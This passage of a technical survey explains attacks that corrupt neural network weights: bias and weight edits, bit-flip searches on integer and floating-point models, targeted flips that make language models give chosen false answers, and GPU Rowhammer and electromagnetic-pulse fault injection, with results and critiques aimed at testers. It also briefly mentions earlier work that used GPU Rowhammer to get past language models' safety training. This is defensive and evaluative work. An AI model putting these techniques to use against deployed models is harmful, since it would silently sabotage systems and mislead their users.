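The L2 figure is higher partly because the test is easier. An L2 norm of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3 levels, compared with 8 in the L∞ test. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget. Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress.

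All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that takes a trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal activations around their averages, which could interfere with gradients. The original paper, *MeanSparse* (2024), includes an adaptive attack that tries to avoid changing the suppressed features. On a ResNet-18, this attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary fifty-step PGD did, though a significant part of the improvement from MeanSparse remained. The leading networks are much larger, but their true robustness may also be somewhat below the AutoAttack figures. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. It also excludes some kinds of models, such as classifiers whose input gradients are generally zero.

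AutoAttack's results seem fairly reliable for ordinary networks at a fixed norm and budget. Pan compared it with a separate strong attack, constraint relaxation, on CIFAR-10 networks from 22 training methods. The two attacks agreed to within 0.2 points for 21 of the methods. For the other method, AutoAttack gave 32.46% and constraint relaxation gave 39.77%, but results for that method also varied widely between training runs.

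A reliable attack can still give an inflated score if the test pictures are too similar to the training pictures. Many leading models were trained on huge sets of synthetic pictures, and Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that close similarity between those pictures and the test set may inflate scores. If they are right, the same models would do worse on new pictures under the same attack.

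Treating a result for one norm as general robustness causes a larger overstatement. *Auto-ART* reports that, for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below accuracy under the usual L∞ attack. A model with 65% accuracy under that attack might therefore keep only about 41% if the attacker could also choose the norm.

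## Attacks that change the model's parameters

An AutoAttack score applies only to the weights the model had during the test. To measure the effect of changing them, a tester can copy the model, edit weights in the copy, and run ordinary test images through it. This needs no special hardware because it doesn't involve altering the memory of a running system, which is a separate problem. The tester has to restore the original weights after each trial, or the damage will accumulate.

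Many papers report the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy before the attack. The drop seldom reaches 100%, because even random guesses are sometimes right. With ten classes, a fall from 98% to 10% is a relative drop of about 90%, and it leaves the model no more accurate than random guessing.

### The single bias and gradient descent attacks

The simpler of the two 2017 attacks by Liu and colleagues changes a single bias. In the output layer, the score of class j is

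Zⱼ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ,

where h is the list of numbers from the previous layer and bⱼ is the bias. The attacker raises the bias of the wanted class until that class has the highest score. If a picture scores 9 for "panda" and 6 for "gibbon", raising the gibbon bias by slightly more than 3 changes the label. But the model adds the same bias for every picture, so any other picture on which "gibbon" trailed by 3 or less also becomes a gibbon. Khalid and colleagues accordingly describe this attack as one for cases where stealth doesn't matter.

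The attacker can also change a bias in a hidden layer, but according to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), the change must be severe and the attack works only in networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged, so a huge positive bias produces a huge output, whereas a sigmoid unit can't output more than 1, however large its bias.

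The gradient descent attack changes many weights slightly:

1. Choose a picture, a wrong label and a layer to modify.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in that layer, and step towards the wrong label. Repeat until the label changes.
3. Set the smallest weight change back to zero and check that the picture still gets the wrong label. Continue until no more changes can go.

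After the third step, the attack still changes about 1,000 parameters, compared with one for the single bias attack. Keeping the changes few and small somewhat limits their effect on other pictures, but the search never checks those pictures. *Fault Sneaking Attack* reports that, in the best case, using this attack to get one picture misclassified lowers accuracy by 3.86 points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10.

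### Weight changes in the running example

The gradient of the running example's loss with respect to its weights is −c·x. No pixel value is negative, so the FGS rule applied to weights lowers them all by the same amount, except those on pure black pixels, which don't affect the score. The pixels sum to 5,000, so lowering the weights by 0.0004 cuts the score by 0.0004 × 5,000 = 2.0, from +1.5 to −0.5.

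The smallest step that works is 1.5/5,000 = 0.0003 per weight. FGS on the picture needs 0.0075 per pixel, 25 times as much, because the absolute values of the weights sum to only 199.

The score of every other picture with a total brightness of 5,000 also drops by exactly 2.0, and the score of a picture half as bright drops by 1.0. Pictures of the same class that scored between 0 and 2.0 now get the wrong label. Pictures of the other class should have negative scores, so the attack only makes the model more confident about them. All the new errors are therefore in one class, and overall accuracy alone understates the damage to it.

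The attacker can get the same wrong label by reversing one weight. Changing a weight of +1 to −1 at a pixel of 0.9 lowers the score by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, to −0.3. This alters one parameter instead of 10,000, but the L2 norm of the change is 2 instead of 0.04, so which attack is smaller depends on whether the budget limits the number of changed parameters or the L2 norm. The effect on other pictures now depends only on their value at that pixel, so a picture with a value of 0.1 there has its score lowered by only 0.2.

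Few of the 10,000 weights can change the label when reversed alone. Only 50 are +1, and reversing one of these changes the label only if its pixel is above 0.75. If a quarter of those 50 pixels are that bright, reversing any one of about 12 weights is enough. Reversing a small weight moves the score by at most 0.02, which is too little to change the label.

### Preserving the other answers

The fault sneaking attack of 2019 adds the missing check. The attacker collects R pictures, picks wrong labels for S of them, and requires the other R − S to keep their labels. For each picture the penalty is

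max(highest score of any other class − score of the required class, 0),

which is zero once the required class is ahead. The attacker looks for the weight change δ that minimises the sum of these penalties, each with its own multiplier, plus either the L2 norm of δ or the number of parameters it changes.

Ordinary gradient descent can't minimise the number of altered parameters, so the solver alternates between two easier problems. The first reduces the labelling penalties, and the second sets to zero any change whose square is below a threshold. A further update brings the two solutions closer together. With S = 1 and R = 10, the version that minimises the number of altered parameters changed 1,026 of them, compared with 1,431 for the L2 version, but the first version's changes had more than twice the L2 norm.

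The number of pictures whose labels the attacker protects has a large effect on accuracy. These are the results on MNIST for a network that was 99.5% accurate before the attack:

| Pictures in total (R) | 1 to mislabel | 4 to mislabel | 16 to mislabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 64.7% | 29.7% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.9% |

The last column makes the attack look better than it is. *Fault Sneaking Attack* reports that almost all the chosen pictures get their wrong labels when fewer than ten are chosen, but that the number of successes stays at around ten when more are chosen. The network with 96.9% accuracy therefore gave only some of the 16 wrong answers. A tester should report the success rate beside the accuracy, and measure accuracy on pictures that weren't among the R.

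The attack targeted the last layer because that layer required the fewest changes. To mislabel one picture, without having to preserve the labels of any others, the attacker altered 222 of the layer's 2,010 parameters, compared with 14,016 of 205,000 in the first fully connected layer. Changing only biases took two parameters for one picture and four for two pictures, but failed for four or more pictures. A bias shifts the scores of all pictures equally, which makes it hard to give several pictures different labels.

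### How a computer stores weights as integers

The attacks so far treat a weight as a number that the attacker can adjust freely. In memory it is a row of bits, and a hardware fault inverts one bit at a time. Many deployed models use 8-bit integers, since these take less space than the 32-bit numbers common in training. Converting a model to such a format is quantisation. A layer has a step size Δ, and each weight is a whole number of steps:

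w = Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀),

where each b is 0 or 1. The top bit, b₇, counts negatively, so the range runs from −128 to +127 steps. The bits 00000101 stand for 5 steps. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4 steps, and flipping the top bit gives 5 − 128 = −123.

Flipping a weight's top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, whatever its value was. Weights in the same group share a step size, usually their largest absolute value divided by 127, so one flip moves any of them by about that largest value.

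In the running example the largest weight is 1, so the step is 1/127 ≈ 0.0079. The attacker can't lower every weight by 0.0004, because that is only a twentieth of a step. The attacker could lower some weights by one step each, but this would take about 380 weights if their pixels are 0.5. Flipping the top bit of two weights whose pixels are 0.9 lowers the score by 1.81, which is enough if the score is near 1.5 after the weights are rounded.

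### The bit-flip attack

Rakin and colleagues search for the few bits that do the most damage. Backpropagation gives the gradient for each weight, and the chain rule turns it into a gradient for each bit:

- for bits 0 to 6, ∂J/∂bᵢ = 2ⁱΔ × ∂J/∂w;
- for the top bit, ∂J/∂b₇ = −128Δ × ∂J/∂w.

The direction of the change comes from FGS, which would add the sign of the gradient to each bit. A bit can't go above 1 or below 0, so the rule is to flip a 0 if its gradient is positive, flip a 1 if its gradient is negative, and leave every other bit unchanged. In the running example, raising the loss means lowering weights, so the rule allows a top-bit flip that turns a positive weight negative but not one that turns a negative weight positive.

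The gradient describes tiny changes, while a flip can move a weight across its whole range. The search therefore uses gradients only to find candidates, and then tries them:

1. Run a batch of pictures through the model and compute the gradient for every bit.
2. In one layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient among those the sign rule allows.
3. Run the batch again, record the loss, and restore the bit.
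4. Do the same for every other layer.
5. Permanently flip the candidate that raised the loss most, and start again with new gradients.

ResNet-18 has about 20 layers of weights, so each permanent flip takes one backward pass and about 20 trial runs. Trying all 93 million bits separately would take 93 million runs.

On ImageNet, flipping 13 chosen bits reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The network tolerates typical memory errors well, but random flips are a poor test of how it would withstand an attacker who chooses which few bits to flip.

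### Why one exponent bit can ruin a floating-point model

A 32-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e from 0 to 255, and 23 fraction bits that form a number m. Its value is

w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2²³).

The top exponent bit adds 128 to e. It is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all weights in a typical network. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. Flipping the 16th fraction bit of 0.15625 instead changes the value by less than 0.00001.

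The table shows what one flip does to the running example, always at a pixel of 0.9 and from a score of +1.5:

| Storage and original weight | Bit flipped | New weight | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float, +1 | lowest fraction bit | 1.0000001 | +1.5 |
| 32-bit float, +1 | sign | −1 | −0.3 |
| 32-bit float, −0.01 | top exponent bit | −3.4 × 10³⁶ | −3.1 × 10³⁶ |
| 8-bit integer, +1 | top bit | −0.008 | +0.59 |
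| 8-bit integer, +0.01 | top bit | −1 | +0.59 |

After the exponent flip, the model gives the same label to every picture that isn't almost perfectly black at that pixel, regardless of the other 9,999 weights. The two integer rows have the same score because a top-bit flip changes every weight by the same amount. In a floating-point model, a sign flip changes a large weight more than a small one.

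Hong and colleagues flipped every parameter bit in eight small MNIST networks, one at a time. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if any single flip caused a relative accuracy drop above 10%. In most of the networks, about half the parameters were vulnerable, nearly all because of exponent bits. For larger networks they tested only samples of the parameters, since a full test of VGG16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days. Between 40% and 49% of those parameters were vulnerable. In all 19 networks they studied, at least one bit flip caused a drop above 90%.

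About half of the weights are vulnerable, which is roughly the share that are positive. When a bit flip makes a positive weight enormous, it usually sends a huge number through a ReLU unit, while an enormous negative weight usually makes the unit output zero, which the rest of the network can often tolerate. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a unit that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share rose to 99%. Storing an MNIST network's weights in low-precision formats cut the vulnerable share from 50% to between 1% and 2%, because a flip in these formats can't take a weight far outside its normal range.

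Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, found a quick way to rank exponent bits. Treating the top exponent bit as a continuous number and differentiating gives

∂J/∂b = 128 × ln 2 × w × ∂J/∂w.

The ranking therefore needs only the product of each weight and its gradient, which takes a single backward pass to compute. As in the attack of Rakin and colleagues, the attacker skips bits that can only flip in the wrong direction. On a small MNIST network, the top-ranked flip caused an average relative drop of 87%, compared with 88% for the best flip found by exhaustive search.

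Their random baseline is harder to explain. One random flip of the most significant bit caused no measurable drop in either of their two networks, over 15 repeats. If half of all parameters were vulnerable, 15 harmless flips in a row would happen about once in 33,000 attempts. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict. The baseline may have flipped a different bit, such as the sign, so a tester should state the exact bit position for both random and chosen flips. Until someone resolves this, it is safest to apply Khalid and colleagues' statement that flipping one top exponent bit can make a network's output completely random to only some weights.

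A weight of 10³⁷ is easy to notice, so Levy and colleagues tested a version of the attack that accepts a flip only if the new value stays within the range of the original weights. One such flip had no effect, but 70 flips caused a relative drop of 84% in a VGG network and 86% in the small one. Recomputing the gradients often made the attack stronger. Choosing all 70 flips at once caused a drop of only 8% in the VGG network.

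### Choosing sign bits without any data

All these searches require the attacker to run the model. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that chooses its targets by reading only the weights. It picks the largest weights in the first few layers and flips their sign bits, taking at most one weight from each convolutional kernel, the small grid of weights that detects one pattern. Two flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For many of the 48 ImageNet networks in the study, up to 100,000 random sign flips didn't consistently reduce accuracy.

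Limiting the attack to one sign flip per kernel prevents the changes from cancelling each other. Flipping the signs of weights wᵢ and wⱼ changes the kernel's output by −2(wᵢxᵢ + wⱼxⱼ). An edge detector has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the two terms often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The layer matters even more than the size of the weight. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, one flip caused these relative drops:

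| Where the attacker looked for the largest weight | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| First 2, 5 or 10 layers | 93.9% |
| First layer only | 59.5% |
| All layers | 0.13% |
| Last 10 layers | 0.01% |

Early layers detect edges and other simple features that every later layer uses, so an error there spreads. The fault sneaking attack modifies the last layer instead because it aims to change a few of the model's answers and preserve the rest.

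An optional step refines the choice of weights by running the model once forwards and once backwards on random input. The method also works on networks that locate objects in pictures, where one or two flips collapsed Mask R-CNN and YOLOv8-seg.

### Flipping bits to change one picture's label

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, combine the aim of the fault sneaking attack with a limit, k, on the number of flipped bits. The attacker chooses one picture and a wrong target class for it, and may alter only the last-layer weights of the correct and target classes. The first part of the loss is zero only when the target class scores above every other class by a set margin and the correct class has fallen below by the same margin. The second part is the ordinary loss on a few hundred other pictures, which discourages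 changes that cause errors on other inputs.

Every bit must end up as 0 or 1, which makes an exact search very slow. Bai and colleagues make the problem continuous by replacing this requirement with two geometric ones. A list of n numbers contains only zeros and ones exactly when it lies both in the cube from 0 to 1 and on the sphere that shares the cube's centre and passes through its corners. The solver moves the list by gradient descent while pulling it towards the cube, the sphere and the limit k.

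They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one at a time, on an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 69.50% accuracy:

| Method | Pictures given the wanted label | Average flips | Accuracy on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 100% | 277,424 | 59.33% |
| Fault sneaking | 99.7% | 441 | 69.27% |
| Gradient descent attack | 100% | 18.5 | 69.26% |
| Bai and colleagues | 100% | 7.37 | 69.41% |

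The number of flips varies by network, and on VGG the same method needed about 70. The gradient descent attack does well here although it does not take other pictures into account, probably because changing a few last-layer weights affects few of them.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of stealth with 1,000 classes, so the loss of only 0.09 points is weak evidence that the attack is hard to notice. Each class has 0.1% of the pictures, so if the model stopped recognising one class, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.07 points. On CIFAR-10, where each class has a tenth of the pictures, the attack took 5.57 flips and accuracy fell from 92.16% to 88.20%. The drop would be about the same if the model stopped recognising just over 40% of the pictures it had classified correctly in one class. A tester should report accuracy separately for the two classes whose weights changed.

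### Chosen flips in language models

The same methods work on language models, where the usual measure of damage is perplexity. It shows how badly a model predicts the next token (piece of text). A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Intact models in these tests typically score around 10.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, ran the bit search of Rakin and colleagues on eight 8-bit language models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model's perplexity rose above 100 after between 2 and 18 bit flips. Galil and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% with two sign flips. That model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and the two flips were in different experts. Neither large size nor the use of experts protected the models in these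 tests.

The damage a single bit flip can cause depends on how the attacker chooses the bit. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped 64 bits from each of five selection methods, one at a time, in three 8-bit models. For three of the methods, the table shows how many of the 64 bits raised perplexity to at least 1,000 and how many halved accuracy on multiple-choice questions. AttentionBreaker is an attack that uses an evolutionary search.

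| Bits chosen by | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: perplexity | Mistral-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and layer, as in Galil and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit search of Rakin and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| AttentionBreaker | 61 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

No method was best on all three models, so a tester who uses only one method could wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Choosing the largest weights probably did badly because the weights were stored as 8-bit integers. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes a large weight no more than a small one.

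Guessing probably explains the difference between the Llama columns, where 61 flips wrecked its text predictions but only one halved its accuracy. Llama answered 47.1% of the questions correctly before the attack. Guessing among four options gets 25%, so falling to that level is a relative drop of 47%, just short of half. For Mistral, which started at 64.1%, it is a drop of 61%. Wang and colleagues also flipped the same 64 bits in models that contain a version of Llama and answer open questions about pictures. Guessing doesn't help with those questions, and every flip at least halved accuracy. They didn't repeat the search on those models, so an attacker could choose bits on a public language model and use them against a product built from it.

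These attacks only cause failures. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. In their illustration, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and still answers other questions correctly. The search repeats these steps:

1. Compute a loss that counts only the keywords of the false answer, such as the tokens of the name. The rest of the sentence doesn't matter.
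2. Add related questions whose answers should stay the same.
3. Shortlist 100 bits by their estimated effect on this loss.
4. Score each one by how much it helps the false answer, minus a penalty for damage on unrelated text, and flip the best.

The search stops when the answer changes or after 50 flips. It succeeded with fewer than 50 flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, sometimes with only a handful. Guo and colleagues tested 8-bit integers and floating-point formats, and describe integers as harder to attack because no flip can push a weight outside its fixed range. Floating-point formats give the attacker more choice, but flipping the top exponent bit can produce an infinite value and cause computation errors, which doesn't help someone who wants one plausible wrong answer.

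### Random flips can also be catastrophic

Random bit flips usually do little harm, but Liu and Chen found exceptions. They ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model stored in 8-bit integers, and gave every bit in its main weight matrices a 0.03% chance of flipping. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of the trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. In most of the other trials, it stayed close to normal.

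These trials are much harsher than the 100 random flips on ResNet-18. The matrices hold about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. But the number of flips doesn't seem to have caused the collapses. Liu and Chen took some of the worst trials, narrowed down the set of flipped bits, and replayed individual flips on an intact model. Some single flips reproduced the collapse.

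The damaging bits they traced all belonged to weights that multiply the same internal value, number 706 in its layer. This value reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by ΔW changes the layer's output by x × ΔW, where x is the value the weight multiplies. The same flip therefore changes the output about 30 times as much when x is 6 as when x is 0.2.

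If one bit caused each collapse, a 5.2% rate implies roughly 180 such bits among the 680 million. A tester who flipped 100 random bits would hit one of them less than once in 30,000 trials. Such a test can estimate the effect of an ordinary memory error, but it would almost never reveal these bits.

The risk also varies between models of similar size. In 1,000 trials per model, with the same chance of flipping each bit, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 3.4% of trials and Llama-2-7B in 0.1%, although both had between 15 and 16 million flips per trial.

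## What it takes to alter stored weights on real hardware

Most of the researchers in the previous section flipped bits only in a software copy of the model. Changing the weights on someone else's machine is harder, and each way of doing it requires the attacker to have some kind of access already:

| Route | What the attacker must already have | Control over which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the model file | permission to write to wherever the file is stored | complete |
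| Rowhammer (disturbing the memory) | the ability to run programs on hardware with vulnerable memory | a limited set of weak memory cells |
| Electromagnetic pulse or laser | physical access to the device, and for a laser usually an opened chip | for a pulse, a whole region of the memory |

An attacker who can write to the model file can make any change described in the previous section, including tiny adjustments to thousands of weights. The change takes effect when a program next loads the file. The attacker needs no hardware skills, since a stolen password may be enough. They could also replace the whole model, so they have little reason to limit the number of changes except to avoid notice.

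An attacker can use Rowhammer to change the victim's memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows, and a bit flips if enough charge leaks before the chip next refreshes its row. Many chips detect rows that are read unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, so attackers also read decoy rows to overload this protection. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade, but most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory.

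### GPUHammer: eight flips on one card

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested four memory banks (large blocks of rows) on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. After about 30 hours on each bank, they found eight bits that would flip. The same tests found none on an A100, a data-centre card, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

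They tried four of the eight flips on five ImageNet models that stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. One of the flips had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |

The paper describes these as drops of 56% to 80%, measured in percentage points. Every model lost more than 99% of its original accuracy and did no better than random guessing.

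A second flip did about the same damage, and the other two did almost none. The two harmful flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. In this format, flipping that bit multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In the running example, a weight of −0.01 would become about −655, which at a pixel of 0.9 would lower the score from +1.5 to about −588. The other two flips hit fraction bits and could change a weight by at most about 6%. None of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little damage to models in that format.

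Each accuracy in the table is the lowest from 50 attempts. For each attempt, Lin and colleagues moved the model to a different place in memory so that the flip would hit a different weight. All 50 attempts took about 30 minutes per model, but eight were enough to bring the average relative drop in accuracy above 99%.

The attack also depended on several conditions:

- The attacker runs code on the same GPU as the victim, with the two programs taking turns.
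- The victim's weights are in the same memory bank as data that the attacker controls.
- The memory manager immediately reuses memory that another program has released, which let the researchers steer the model onto a weak cell. They did not test NVIDIA's standard memory allocator, which waits longer.
- Error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair flips, is off.

Some cloud services let customers share a GPU by taking turns. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same University of Toronto group, reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. But the attack can't reach a victim who has a GPU to themselves, or who shares one that NVIDIA's partitioning feature has divided so that customers never use the same memory bank.

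### The 2026 attacks on GPU memory

The main GPU attacks of 2026 are meant to take control of the whole machine by targeting the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. A suitable bit flip in the attacker's own page table can give them access to all of the GPU's memory, and from there to the computer's main memory. They may then gain root access (full administrative control).

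Three of these attacks became public within two days in April. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes the first two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, as the work of independent teams. Both require the IOMMU to be off, which is the default on many computers. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The third attack, GPUBreach, works with the IOMMU on. GPUThor followed later in the year and works on one card even with ECC on.

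Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared the number of flips that each attack produced on an A6000 with ECC off:

| Attack | Flips per memory bank | What the researchers attacked | Protections that must be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2.0 | model weights | ECC |
| GeForge | 2.2 | the whole machine | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | the whole machine, and the code that runs models | ECC |
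| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | the whole machine | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | the whole machine | none, in its strongest form |

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues point out that GPUHammer's demonstration only made a neural network less accurate. An attacker who controls the machine can do much more, including rewriting any weight, and no longer depends on which cells happen to be weak.

The GPUBreach experiments show that an attacker with this access may not need to change the weights. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch, or decision point, in the code of a standard NVIDIA mathematics library in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%, although every weight was still correct. They also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory, which would let an attacker compute gradients for a white-box input attack. They cite earlier work that used GPU Rowhammer to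 jailbreak language models, or get past their safety training. Of these attacks, only that one and GPUHammer directly concern model weights.

GPUThor produces thousands of times more flips than GPUHammer and can sometimes defeat ECC. The ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two, but three may go unnoticed or cause a wrong repair. With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one double flip per hour on the A6000. Each double flip shuts down the GPU until someone resets it, so an attacker can repeatedly take a model out of service. Some double flips also let the attacker gain root access just before the GPU shut down, but only with the IOMMU off.

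Gaining root access with both protections on required a triple flip, and Lin and colleagues found only one suitable one on that card. They took about four days to locate usable flips. An attacker who wanted to alter weights silently would face the same shortage, with fewer usable locations than GPUHammer's eight.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gains root access on four cards with ECC enabled. The GPUThor paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that didn't offer ECC on them, so the researchers could only estimate how the attack would perform with ECC enabled.

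NVIDIA published a security notice about GPUThor in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, NVIDIA advises owners to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU and not to treat ECC as complete protection. NVIDIA also says in the notice that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer. It is safer to assume that the IOMMU only limits this route, since GPUBreach and the triple-flip version of GPUThor both worked with it on.

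GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested cards that use HBM, the type of memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, or on those that use GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. Researchers may yet find a memory access pattern that works on these cards, since better patterns raised the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in roughly a year.

### Electromagnetic pulses on embedded models

Small devices such as sensors often run a neural network on a cheap chip that an attacker can physically reach. A strong electromagnetic pulse near the chip induces currents that can corrupt its memory. Unlike a laser, the pulse can work through the chip's packaging, and the equipment costs less than a laser setup.

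Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, measured how the format of the weights affects the damage. They loaded parts of four ImageNet models into a 4-megabyte memory chip, fired one pulse at it and read the contents back. They then put the damaged weights into the model and ran it on a separate GPU with 4,096 pictures. They tested 352 damaged versions in total.

The table gives the accuracy after a pulse hit the part of the weights from the beginning, middle or end of the network:

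| Model and weight format | No fault | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
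| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

A pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average, whatever the format, or 2 to 2.5 million flips in 4 megabytes. By comparison, 13 chosen flips ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 in simulation.

Floating-point models nearly always collapsed because some weights became enormous or turned into "not a number", a value that spreads through every calculation it enters. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in a damaged part became "not a number". An integer weight can't leave its fixed range, so the same number of flipped bits does less harm.

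Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best balance of accuracy and resistance, and highlight that VGG-11 retained roughly 70% accuracy. It did so only when the pulse hit the middle of the network. VGG-11 has a layer there that takes up about 98 megabytes in this format, and a pulse on 4 megabytes alters only about 0.6% of its weights. The 8-bit ResNet-34 has no layer that large, and its accuracy fell to 0.12% when the pulse hit the middle. Damage to the first part ruined the accuracy of every network in the table, in every format.

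The pulse produced the same pattern of damage each time at a given position, even days later, so an attacker could rehearse on an identical device. But the memory chip had no ECC, and the model wasn't running on the device under attack. Breier and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment on dedicated low-power hardware, in which pulses during the loading of 8-bit weights reduced accuracy by up to 40%. In another experiment, electromagnetic and laser faults made a microcontroller skip a single instruction, which changed the model's prediction. Like the GPUBreach code change, these faults affected the calculation but not the stored weights.

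### How far simulated flips are from physical ones

The bit searches in the previous section assume that an attacker can flip any bit in the model. Rowhammer can flip only the memory cells that happen to be weak. The direction of the flip also matters, because if the chosen bit of a weight already has the value that the flip would produce, it doesn't change. Six of GPUHammer's eight flips changed a 0 to a 1, and the other two changed a 1 to a 0.

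GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte amounts to about one weak cell in every 540 million bits. Suppose an attacker wants to flip one particular bit and can move the whole model through an A6000's 48 gigabytes in steps of 256 bytes, the finest step the experiment's memory manager allowed. That gives about 201 million positions. If the weak cells are scattered evenly, the expected number of these that put the chosen bit on a weak cell is 0.4, so probably none does.

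At GPUThor's rate on the same type of card, with ECC off, about one bit in 75,000 is weak, and roughly 2,700 positions would work for one particular bit. For two particular bits at once, the expected number falls to 0.04. The 13 bits that ruined ResNet-18 would be out of reach unless the attacker could place different parts of the model separately. These estimates favor the attacker because they ignore the direction of the flips and assume that all of the memory is available.

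GPUHammer avoided this problem by finding the weak cells first and then trying different weights in them. This works well against floating-point models because they have many weights where a flip can do serious damage. It's much less promising against an 8-bit model that takes several chosen flips to break, or for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer.

A tester can make a simulation more realistic by randomly marking bits as weak at a published rate, giving each a fixed flip direction, and limiting the search to those flips. Repeating this with many random sets of weak bits estimates how often an attack would succeed on a real card. An unrestricted search still gives a useful worst case, and it is the right test for an attacker who can edit the model file.

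### Has anyone attacked a deployed model?

There appears to be no public report of anyone using Rowhammer or a physical fault to alter the weights of a deployed service. In all the experiments above, the researchers attacked models they were running themselves. The GPUThor tests came closest to a real service. Lin and colleagues flipped bits at high rates on ordinary commercial cards rented in the cloud, but they were measuring flips and didn't target another customer's model.

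The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. With ECC off, the hardware does not record flipped bits. An operator whose model suddenly fails may restart it, which reloads the correct weights from the file and erases the evidence.

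## How input attacks and parameter attacks differ, and how to tell which one occurred

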